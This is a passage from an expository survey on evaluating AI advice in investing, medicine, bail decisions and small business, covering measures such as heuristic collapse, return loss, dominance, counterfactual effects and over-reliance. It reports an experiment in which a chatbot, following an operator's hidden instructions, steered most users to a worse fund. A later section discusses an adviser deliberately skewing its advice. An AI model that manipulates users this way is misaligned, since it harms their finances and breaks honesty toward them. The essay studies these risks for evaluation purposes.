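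In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income carried very little. Ross and Lo call this *heuristic collapse*, meaning that a decision with many factors is reduced to one or two. Their score for it is the sum of the squares of each trait's share of the weight, which is 1 if a single trait decides everything and 0.1 if ten traits matter equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on its allocation to shares. The newer GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

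Ross and Lo's method doesn't require them to know the right portfolio for anyone, since they argue only that no single trait should determine it. But giving risk tolerance a heavy weight is not necessarily a mistake. In a standard formula by the economist Robert Merton, the best share of wealth to put in a risky fund is the fund's average extra return divided by γ times the variance (the square of the standard deviation), where γ measures the saver's aversion to risk. For the saver with logarithmic utility, γ is 1 and the share is 0.02 / (1 × 0.25²), or 32%. The only personal detail in the formula is γ. Because it leaves out wages and planned purchases, an auditor could test whether the recommendation responds to them, for example by keeping the stated risk tolerance fixed and adding a house purchase next year.

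Giving the models web search improved diversification, but in three of the four it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

Chatbots may also recommend too little risk. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended more cautious portfolios than the professionals did, which could cost a client up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years. Some clients would reasonably accept lower returns for more safety, but the study found that the cautious portfolios did little to reduce long-term volatility.

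A chatbot that doesn't ask about a user's risk tolerance has to assume one. Cho and colleagues told three models from 2024 to imagine being an individual investor and fill in a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab, 100 times each. GPT-4o's average risk score was 24.7, compared with 20.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.7 for Llama 3.1. When the instruction described a risk-averse person, the scores fell to between 9 and 11, and for a risk-seeking person they rose to between 34 and 39. The models adjusted to a stated attitude, but their defaults differed, so a user who says nothing about risk might get bolder advice from one chatbot than from another. However, a model's advice may not match its answers to a questionnaire in character, and newer models may have different defaults.

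*Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Cho and Kim, 2026) removes uncertainty about the client's wishes by stating the goal. Each of its 9,500 multiple-choice questions names some assets, a period and an objective, such as the lowest volatility, and offers four portfolios, one of which is mathematically best. On questions about the highest Sharpe ratio, all three of the 2024 models tested were right less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The models had no price data or calculator, so the questions partly tested their memory of how the assets had performed. Cho and Kim acknowledge that a system with an optimisation tool could find the right answers. A good score would also not show whether the stated objective suits the user.

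### Advice to the same person on two different days

If chatbots rely so heavily on stated risk tolerance, they also pass on any errors in it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. People chose from four levels, ranging from no risk to substantial risk, and 41% chose a different level the second time.

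Bakshi and colleagues turned 800 of these households into client profiles and asked seven current models what percentage of each household's savings should be in shares. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping every other detail the same. Averaged over all the households, each model's recommended percentage moved by between 10 and 16 percentage points. Where a household had given a different answer the second time, it moved by between 24 and 35 points on average. Asking the same question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models' randomness explains little of the difference.

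Some people may really have become more cautious after the 2008 financial crisis. But Bakshi and colleagues found similar swings in 171 people in Basel and Berlin who rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

They also calculated how far the advice should move if the answer is partly noise. Statisticians have a standard method for this, which pulls an unreliable answer towards what the person's other details predict:

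estimated attitude = predicted answer + λ × (stated answer − predicted answer)

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two answers (0.47), and R² is the proportion of the variation in answers that age, income and the other details explain (0.21). That makes λ about 0.33. If the details predict level 2 but the client ticks level 3, the best estimate is 2.33. Applying this correction to the models would cut the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

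Bakshi and colleagues did not measure harm to clients, but the running example gives a rough idea of its size. The saver with logarithmic utility does best with about a third of the money in the fund, a mix worth as much to the saver as a guaranteed £20,666. If one careless tick leads a chatbot to recommend two-thirds instead, that figure falls to £20,599, a loss of £67 or about 0.3% for the year. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so advice that is out by only 10 points loses the saver about £6. Noisy answers therefore mostly harm the minority of clients whose advice moves a long way, and the harm is modest unless the bad allocation lasts for years.

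Correcting for the noise can also hurt clients who meant what they said. When Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that the answer was unreliable, the recommended share for people unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. Asking the client works better. In a scripted test, one clarifying question reduced the average swing caused by a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9, while the models still responded to changes the client confirmed. Real clients may find it harder than scripted ones to identify which answer was the mistake.

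### Measuring the return lost at a given level of risk

An evaluator can take the risk in a user's portfolio as given instead of judging how much risk the user should take. *Return loss* is the expected return an investor misses at that level of risk because the portfolio is poorly diversified. If the saver's fund averages 5% a year and a well-diversified portfolio with the same standard deviation would average 7%, the return loss is 2 percentage points a year. Anyone who wants that much risk would prefer the diversified portfolio.

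Baldinger's *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (2026) applies this measure to customers of a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She could see the investors' questions, the assistant's answers and the trades that followed. Because investors adopted the assistant at different times, she could compare their behaviour before and after. Adoption raised index funds' share of new purchases by 7.6 percentage points and cut return loss by 0.43 percentage points a year, or £86 a year on £20,000. The least diversified portfolios improved by 1.01 percentage points.

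Investors who adopt an assistant may already be planning to tidy up their finances. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), an article by Baldinger's PhD adviser, describes a second test that avoids this problem. In December 2025 the platform rewrote the assistant's instructions to encourage it to name specific investments, and in January it reversed the change. The share of answers that recommended a particular purchase rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points under the new instructions and fell by 8 points afterwards.

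Return loss is an estimate of expected returns, not investors' actual gains. It also doesn't measure whether the amount of risk suits the investor. Gupta reports that 54% of the assistant's recommendations were for a single fund covering the whole US stock market. A house buyer who put £20,000 in that fund would have almost no return loss but could still lose money needed for the purchase.

The improvement also depends on what investors ask. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026, *AI Managed Household Portfolios*) asked several language models for stock recommendations each day and got undiversified portfolios of large companies that had drawn media attention and whose shares had recently risen. Investors on Baldinger's platform could ask more general questions, and the assistant could see their existing holdings. When investors did not mention a particular share, about 90% of the assistant's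 buy recommendations were for funds.

### Options that are worse for everyone

Some recommendations are wrong whatever the user's attitude to risk. An option is *dominated* if another option is better in every possible outcome. If the saver doesn't need the money during the year and both banks are equally safe, a current account that pays nothing is dominated by a deposit that pays 3%. An evaluator can mark advice to choose the current account as a mistake without knowing the saver's utility function.

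*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment built around such a choice. Participants decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final value. After both fees, someone investing 45 units in a period would have 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units in fund A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 in fund B. Someone investing 100 units would have 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B. The index's movements multiply both figures equally, so fund A is always better for people investing up to 66 units and fund B for those investing 67 or more.

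In an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 64% of investors who received no advice chose the better fund. Other investors talked either to a chatbot instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, or to another participant who would earn £2.50 if the investor picked a particular fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
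|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, described as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers in both directions. People who learned that the bank had a financial interest in their choice followed its chatbot just as often, although they didn't know which fund the bank preferred. Participants earned only £4.46 on average, including a fixed fee, and people may take more care with their own savings.

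When Greubel and colleagues asked the chatbot, GPT-5 mini, neutral questions about 1,000 investment amounts, it picked the better fund 99% of the time. But it led most of its users to the worse fund when its instructions told it to. An audit of the model without those instructions would have given it a near-perfect score, so evaluators need to test the product that users see, including the operator's hidden instructions.

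Few real choices include an option that is worse in every outcome, but weaker forms of dominance apply to more of them. If two funds each return either £26,000 or £16,000, and one has a 60% chance of the higher sum and the other 50%, everyone who prefers more money should choose the 60% fund, even though it will sometimes do worse. An even chance of £30,000 or £12,000 has the same £21,000 average as the saver's fund but a wider spread, so every risk-averse person should prefer the saver's fund. An evaluator can use these comparisons to catch clear errors, but not to choose between the saver's fund and the deposit, because reasonable savers differ on that choice.

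### Whether the recommendations fit together

Another test that needs no utility function is to ask an adviser about the same user several times, with different lists of options. Suppose a chatbot recommends the deposit when the choice is between the deposit and the fund, but recommends the fund when the list also includes a current account. Nothing about the saver has changed, so no single ranking of the options can justify both answers. Together they break the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, the economists' rule that someone who chooses x when y is available should never choose y when x is available.

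An evaluator can vary the deposit rate in the same way. A chatbot that treats the saver consistently should recommend the fund when the rate is low and switch to the deposit once, at some higher rate. The rate at which it switches shows the certainty equivalent implied by its advice. For the saver with logarithmic utility, that rate should be just under 2%, because the certainty equivalent of £20,396 is 1.98% more than £20,000.

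Passing consistency tests doesn't make the advice right for the user. A chatbot that told every saver to choose the deposit would be consistent but wrong for risk-neutral savers. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) point out that an AI adviser may also misread the list of options. They prove that its recommendations fit some fixed ranking combined with a stable misreading if and only if they contain no cycles of a certain kind, though more than one ranking may fit.

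For example, a chatbot that recommended the deposit whatever the list said might rank the deposit first, or it might rank it last but read every list as containing only the deposit. Either way a cautious saver gets good advice, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the chatbot shares the saver's ranking. Kops and Tsakas show that the evaluator can recover the chatbot's ranking only under stronger conditions. One is that the adviser gives different answers to any two single-option lists whose options differ.

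### When the adviser changes the user's mind

Advice can change the user's values, which the evaluator has so far treated as fixed. In an experiment reported in *The Double-Edged Mind*, 374 people made investment decisions with a search engine, a chatbot or no extra source of information. People with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested.

Advice can change a user's risk tolerance, which is a problem for anyone who measures it after the advice. Suppose a chatbot persuades the saver with logarithmic utility to stop worrying about risk and buy the fund. An evaluator who uses the saver's new attitude will record a gain of £400, while one who uses the old attitude will record a loss of £204. Scoring by the new attitude rewards an adviser for making users bolder, since bolder users value risky advice more.

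Measuring risk tolerance before the conversation removes this incentive, but it ignores anything the user learns. Many people avoid shares because they overestimate the danger, and a good adviser should correct them. An evaluator can separate changes in users' beliefs from changes in their risk tolerance by asking what they expect to happen as well as how they feel about risk. Suppose the saver with logarithmic utility first thinks that the fund has a 30% chance of a gain, and learns from the chatbot that the chance is 50%. Their threshold for putting all £20,000 in the fund is 52%, so better information alone should not lead them to do it. If they do, the chatbot has changed how they feel about risk, or has talked them into a choice that doesn't fit their own values.

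People can change their values for good reasons, and an evaluator has no neutral way to decide which attitude should count. The evaluator can at least score the advice under both the old and new attitudes to see whether the choice between them matters. Advice to move idle money into the deposit is good under either attitude, while advice to put everything in the fund is good only under the saver's new one.

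## What the user would have done without the advice

Even if evaluators know exactly what each option is worth to a saver, they cannot tell how much the advice helped without knowing what the saver would have done otherwise. They cannot observe that directly, because the same saver cannot both get the advice and not get it. They have to infer it by comparing people, and the easiest comparison, between those who followed the advice and those who did not, is often misleading.

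### Four kinds of user

Suppose 100 savers with logarithmic utility choose between the fund and the deposit, and a chatbot advises all of them to choose the deposit, which is worth £204 more to each of them. Some would have chosen the deposit anyway (*always-takers*), some switch to it because of the advice (*compliers*), some choose the fund regardless (*never-takers*), and a few might choose the fund because the chatbot advised against it (*defiers*).

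| Kind of saver | Choice without advice | Choice with advice | Number | Gain per saver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the deposit anyway | Deposit | Deposit | 60 | £0 |
| Persuaded | Fund | Deposit | 15 | £204 |
| Ignores the advice | Fund | Fund | 25 | £0 |
| Does the opposite | Deposit | Fund | 0 | −£204 |

The advice is worth £3,060 in total, or £30.60 a head. But the evaluator sees only that 75 savers chose the deposit after the chatbot recommended it. If the evaluator credits the chatbot with £204 for each of them, the estimate is £153 a head, five times the true value.

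The evaluator can find the right figure by giving the advice to a random half of a larger group of savers. Random choice makes the two halves alike on average, so the half without advice shows what the other half would have done. About 60% of the savers without advice would choose the deposit, against 75% of those with it. The evaluator can then calculate two effects:

effect of offering the advice = average value with the advice − average value without it

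effect on persuaded users = effect of offering / (share taking the action with the advice − share taking it without)

Here the effect of offering the advice is £30.60, and the effect on persuaded users is £30.60 / 0.15 = £204. A bank deciding whether the chatbot is worth its cost needs the £30.60 figure.

The second formula works only if the advice doesn't push anyone towards the opposite choice. Suppose that 55 savers would choose the deposit anyway, 20 are persuaded to choose it, 20 ignore the advice, and five switch from the deposit to the fund because they were advised against it. The evaluator still sees 60 deposits without the advice and 75 with it. If those five savers are very risk-averse, with a γ of 2, each of them loses £790. The advice is then worth only £1.30 per saver, averaged over all 100, and the formula gives £8.67, although no saver gains that amount.

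The formula also requires the advice to affect people only by changing what they choose. A patient who feels calmer after talking to a chatbot benefits even if they do what they had already planned, and the formula would wrongly attribute that benefit to the patients who changed their plans.

The £204 may not apply to the savers who ignored the advice. If they are risk-neutral, the fund is worth £400 more to them than the deposit, and a more persuasive chatbot would make them worse off.

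Advice that changes few people's choices is also hard to test. If only 15% of users change their choice, the average effect is 15% of what it would be if everyone did, and a trial needs about 44 times as many people (1/0.15²) to detect it.

Evaluators who cannot randomise sometimes use people's own earlier choices as the baseline, as Baldinger did with investors who adopted an AI assistant. They can also ask people for their plans before showing them the advice. But people may be reluctant to abandon a plan they have stated, and some would improve theirs just by thinking again.

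### Results that nobody sees

The evaluator needs to know both what people would have done without the advice and how that would have turned out. Fund prices are public, so the evaluator can check how a fund the user didn't buy performed, but in most other fields the result of the option not taken is unknown.

Bail decisions are a well-studied example. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing can release an arrested person on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or demand *cash bail*, a deposit the person must pay to be released. The court later learns whether a person given a signature bond was arrested again, but if the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done with a signature bond. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known result.

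This problem makes simple scores unreliable. A judge who releases only the safest tenth of defendants will have a very low rearrest rate, but that rate doesn't show how many of the detained defendants would also have avoided rearrest.

### Comparing judges, judges with a tool, and the tool alone

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. The researchers randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the tool's recommendation. The defendant doesn't know whether the judge saw it, so the recommendation can affect the defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

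The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who is then rearrested, which is visible, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, which is not. Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 cases:

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested | 150 | 130 |
| Released, not rearrested | 550 | 530 |
| Cash bail, result unknown | 300 | 340 |

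The recommendation prevented 20 mistaken releases. The change in needless bail follows from the middle row. The researchers formed the groups at random, so both contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges with the recommendation released 20 fewer of them, so they must have demanded cash bail from 20 more. The total number of mistakes is therefore unchanged. The evaluator learns how much the number of needless bail decisions changed, but not how many of the 300 or 340 bail decisions were needless.

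Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because the tool never makes the final decision. But researchers can calculate its recommendation for every case, including those where the judge did not see it. Suppose that in 200 cases the tool recommends bail and the judge releases the person, and 50 of these people are rearrested. Following the tool would have prevented 50 mistaken releases but required bail needlessly from 150 people, a net increase of 100 mistakes in these cases.

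In another 100 cases the tool recommends release and the judge demands bail, so nobody knows which was right. If all 100 people would have been rearrested, the tool would make 100 more mistakes than the judge in these cases. If none would have been, it would make 100 fewer. Overall, the tool makes between 0 and 200 more mistakes than the judge. The range is narrow when the tool is more lenient than the judge in only a few cases.

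### What happened in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It calculates the scores from the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of them. In about a quarter of the cases, the defendant committed a new crime.

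The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. If no decisions moved away from the recommendation, about six in 100 changed, so the share of mistakes could have changed by at most about six points. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake.

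The tool alone would have demanded needless bail substantially more often than the judge did, and its rate of mistaken releases was not clearly different. The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, the same information, and it too was harsher than the judge. Whether the judge or the tool is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge was clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At the lower ratios they tested, neither was clearly better.

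These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, presented as an illustration of the method. The method also defines a correct decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime with or without cash bail, the method counts cash bail as correct, even though it would not prevent the crime.

### Does following the advice help?

Studies of AI advice often report how many people followed it, but a high share doesn't show that the advice changed anything. In the trial of GPT-4o by Luettgau and colleagues, 2,302 people in the UK had a 20-minute conversation with the chatbot. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's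 advice.

The 16-point gap doesn't measure the share of people the chatbot persuaded, because the two groups received different advice and the researchers did not ask the control group whether they had done what a chatbot would have recommended for their personal problems. Someone who already planned to see a doctor could truthfully report following a chatbot's advice to see one. To find the baseline, researchers could ask the control group about those problems, generate advice without showing it to them, and later check how many had done what it recommended anyway.

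The researchers combined several questionnaires into a well-being score. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies. The difference was gone at the follow-up, so the personal advice had no detectable lasting benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. Because the conversation itself changed how people felt, dividing the difference in well-being by the share of people persuaded would not give the effect of acting on the advice.

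People who followed their advice improved more on the well-being score than those who did not, by 0.11 among people who got personal advice and by 0.17 in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. Looking only at the first group would have suggested that personal advice helped. People who are ready to make a change may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is, and people who want to please the researchers may report both.

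The trial doesn't show that personal advice is useless. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial didn't compare either conversation with none. Two to three weeks may also be too short for the benefits of changing careers or health habits to appear.

People followed advice on serious matters almost as readily as advice on small ones. More than 60% acted on advice that would have large or lasting consequences. An AI filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial cannot show whether people would have rejected bad advice.

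### When the average hides winners and losers

Advice can have an average effect of zero because it changes nothing, or because it helps some people and harms others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. A random half got access to a WhatsApp assistant, built on GPT-4, that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received standard business guides. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business, so the control group is close to a group without advice.

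The researchers then surveyed the owners four times over two months about their revenue and profits. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. But owners whose businesses had performed below the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, while those above the median may have done more than 15% better. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is stronger than the evidence for either figure alone.

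Weak and strong performers asked similar questions, got similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it. They differed in which suggestions they chose from the nearly two dozen the average owner received. Weaker performers were especially likely to pick generic advice, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which can reduce profits if it does not suit the business. Stronger performers picked suggestions that fitted their situation, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

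An expert who read the assistant's replies would probably have rated the advice that helped and the advice that harmed the same. The usual estimate of the effect on persuaded users would also mislead, because it averages the gains and losses. An evaluator should report the effect of offering advice separately for groups that might use it differently, and choose the groups before seeing the results, as Otis and colleagues did.

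### Good answers that did not reach the user

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared people alone, people with AI and AI alone, and avoided the problem of selective labels. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. Some people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which can search the web), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search.

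| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | Significantly better | No significant difference |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a model. Testing the models alone would have suggested a large benefit, but offering people a model did not improve their choices and made them worse at identifying the condition.

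Bean and colleagues traced much of the loss to the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts they examined, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they had the full scenario. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, but only a third were right, and people were little better than chance at picking out the right ones. When two people described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, one reply recommended emergency care and the other said to lie down in a dark room.

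Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models often scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions where people using them chose correctly less than 20% of the time. When the researchers replaced the people with language models that played patients, the simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people on the same scenarios.

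The models date from 2024, and the participants only imagined their symptoms. Newer models may ask better questions, but they can also give bad advice on their own. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients on seeking care, cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The harm from such errors depends on what the user would have done without the advice. For example, telling someone to wait during an emergency does the most harm if they would otherwise have gone to hospital.

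### Over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following advice that is worse than what the user would otherwise have done, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is better. An uptake figure combines the two. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the neutrally described chatbot moved at least 23 people in 100 towards the better fund when it promoted that fund, and at least 30 in 100 towards the worse fund when it promoted that one. If a bank promoted each fund to half of its customers, about 60% would choose the better one, compared with 64% without advice.

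Uptake can also be a matter of degree. Psychologists measure the *weight of advice*, the proportion of the distance from the user's first answer to the recommended one that the user moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (recommended answer − first answer)

A saver who planned to put 20% of their money in a fund, was advised to put in 40%, and settled on 30% moved halfway toward the advice, for a weight of advice of 0.5. The ideal weight depends on how much the adviser and the user each know, so neither 0 nor 1 is a good target in general.

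In the fund experiment, people were worse off because the advice was bad. Three theoretical papers describe how even accurate advice can worsen decisions.

### The cost of disagreeing with the adviser

A doctor who ignores a warning from an AI tool and misses a disease may face more blame than one who missed it without a warning. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra loss for a mistake that goes against the recommendation. Suppose a needless test counts as a loss of 1 and a missed disease as a loss of 9, so that testing is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If blame adds a loss of 10 for missing a disease after the tool recommended a test, the doctor will follow that recommendation whenever the chance is above 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. A patient whose chance of disease is 7%, even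 after the doctor takes the warning into account, will then get a test that is not worthwhile.

The blame also wastes what the decision-maker knows. In one of their examples, a judge and a tool each see a different score for the same defendant, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the defendant will reoffend if the two scores add up to at least 1. The tool recommends jail if its own score is above one half. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the error rates are:

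| How the judge decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Uses only their own score | 25% |
| Always follows the tool | 25% |
| Combines their own score with the recommendation | 12.5% |
| Combines them, but never overrules a recommendation to jail | 18.75% |

A judge who is afraid to overrule a recommendation to jail loses much of the tool's benefit. If the tool had less information than the judge, a judge who always followed it would make worse decisions than with no tool. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in some settings every possible recommendation rule is worse than giving no recommendation.

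One suggestion is that designers make a tool recommend an action less often if people are afraid to overrule the tool, and let it withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. The best recommendation may therefore differ from the decision the tool would make on its own. A test in which nobody gets into trouble for disagreeing would miss the effect of this fear.

### Searching less after getting advice

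Advice can also stop people from looking for information that would have been more useful than the advice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, give the example of a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient:

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 30% | 1 |
| Condition that makes treatment harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe illness | 10% | 3 |

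Not treating a patient is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests first, and the average value of the decisions is 0.364. Suppose an AI tool then identifies every severe illness without error. The doctor treats those patients, who make up 10% of the total and gain 3 each, for an average value of 0.30 across all patients. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients. Tests could identify those with a mild illness, but the possible gain no longer justifies the effort, so the doctor treats none of the remaining patients. The average value is therefore 0.30, which is 17.6% lower than without the tool.

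The doctor is better off because the effort saved on testing outweighs the loss in the quality of the decisions, but the patients bear that loss. Chen, Lin and Huang prove that advice cannot worsen decisions in this way if there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, because the advice and the tests then address the same question. With three or more, advice can answer one question and discourage people from investigating another. Making advice more informative can therefore worsen decisions at first and improve them only later, as it becomes more informative still.

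The proofs assume that users judge perfectly how much searching is worth the effort, but real people may search more or less than that. Evaluators can still see if advice reduces searching by recording whether people who get advice order fewer tests, read fewer records or make fewer searches than people who don't.

### A second adviser

Someone who gets advice may also ask another chatbot for a second opinion, and the first adviser usually doesn't know whether they will. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) works out how the first adviser should respond. Suppose a saver should put 30% of their money in the fund, but a popular chatbot would recommend 60%. Suppose also that two-thirds of savers will consult that chatbot and settle halfway between its answer and the figure they would otherwise have chosen.

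If the first adviser steers savers to the 30% target, those who also consult the chatbot will end up at 45%. The adviser minimizes the average squared error by steering savers to 20%. Those who don't consult the chatbot then stay at 20% and those who do end up at 40%, so everyone misses the target by 10 points. The adviser could get everyone to exactly 30% if nobody consulted the chatbot, or if everybody did, by steering them to zero. The loss is therefore greatest when the adviser is uncertain who will consult the chatbot.

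An evaluator who judged this adviser's recommendation on its own would call it too cautious, although it brings savers closer to the right amount on average. But an adviser that deliberately skews its advice is less honest with savers who rely only on that advice, and the same method would help an adviser steer people towards its own goals.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment with 69 people, who made forecasts about city services for a university course assignment. When participants saw recommendations from both a workplace AI and a personal AI, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the workplace AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast in their final forecasts. In other rounds, they had to type a code to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, but in only 25% with a ten-character code. Twenty people never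 obtained it, and three always did.

The researchers also tested workplace advice that exactly offset the personal AI's error. Averaging the two recommendations would have given a perfect forecast, but participants' forecasts were still off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the workplace advice was not adjusted. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. Some error remained because participants also relied on their own first forecasts and did not weight the two recommendations equally.

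## Whether harm caused counts more than benefit missed

Advice can improve the average result for its users and still leave some of them worse off than they would have been without it. An average gives a loss the advice caused the same weight as an equal gain it failed to produce. Some researchers think the loss should count for more, while others think this would lead to worse decisions.

Suppose that 50% of patients survive a disease untreated and 60% survive with a drug. A randomised trial can establish both percentages, but not how many patients the drug saves and how many it kills. The drug might save 10 patients in 100 and harm nobody, or it might save 50 who would otherwise have died and kill 40 who would otherwise have lived.

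| Patients in 100 | Gentle drug | Drastic drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 10 |
| Survive only with the drug (saved) | 10 | 50 |
| Survive only without the drug (killed) | 0 | 40 |
| Die either way | 40 | 0 |
| Saved minus killed | +10 | +10 |
| Saved minus twice the number killed | +10 | −30 |

Suppose a gentle drug saves 10 lives and causes no deaths, while a drastic one saves 50 lives and causes 40 deaths. A utility that counts survivors scores both drugs +10. If each death caused counts as much as two lives saved, the gentle drug still scores +10 but the drastic one scores −30, which is worse than no treatment.

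### The argument for looking at what would have happened

The last row of the table uses a *counterfactual utility*. Unlike an ordinary utility, which depends only on the action and its result, it also depends on what would have happened under the other options.

The argument for counterfactual utilities starts with familiar judgements that compare what happened with what would have happened under a different choice. "Do no harm" tells a doctor not to make patients worse off than they would otherwise have been. A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the doctor's mistake harmed them. People who regret a choice compare its result with what another choice would have brought. The next premise is that two options can have identical results and still differ in these comparisons, as the two drugs do. So no score based on results alone can respect these judgements, and an evaluator who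 wants to do so needs a counterfactual utility.

Regret seems to affect how people choose. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so no ordinary utility for money fits both choices. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that a utility with a term for regret can fit them. That helps explain people's behaviour, but it doesn't show that an adviser should choose the same way.

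Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the idea into a formula. They measure harm against a default action, such as no treatment or standard care:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

Patients who do better than they would under the default add nothing to the harm, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. The score for an action is its average utility minus λ × harm, where λ (lambda) is the extra weight on harm. Setting λ to 1 counts harm twice, as in the table.

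Richens and colleagues applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model of how symptoms respond to dose, fitted to data from earlier trials. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose reduced harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. Harm here means symptoms worse than they would have been without the drug. The average improvement hardly changes near 19.3 mg, so a doctor who looks only at the average has little reason to choose a lower dose.

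The 90% figure depends on the model's assumption that random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at any dose, which the trials cannot test.

### The argument for counting only results

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, a doctor needs to know only the chance of each result under each action, given what is known about the patient. Treating whenever recovery is more likely with treatment produces more recoveries than any other rule that uses the same information, so fewer patients recover whenever a counterfactual rule gives different advice. If a doctor refuses to prescribe the drastic drug because of the 40 deaths it causes, 50 patients in 100 survive instead of 60, which Dawid and Senn find hard to call ethical.

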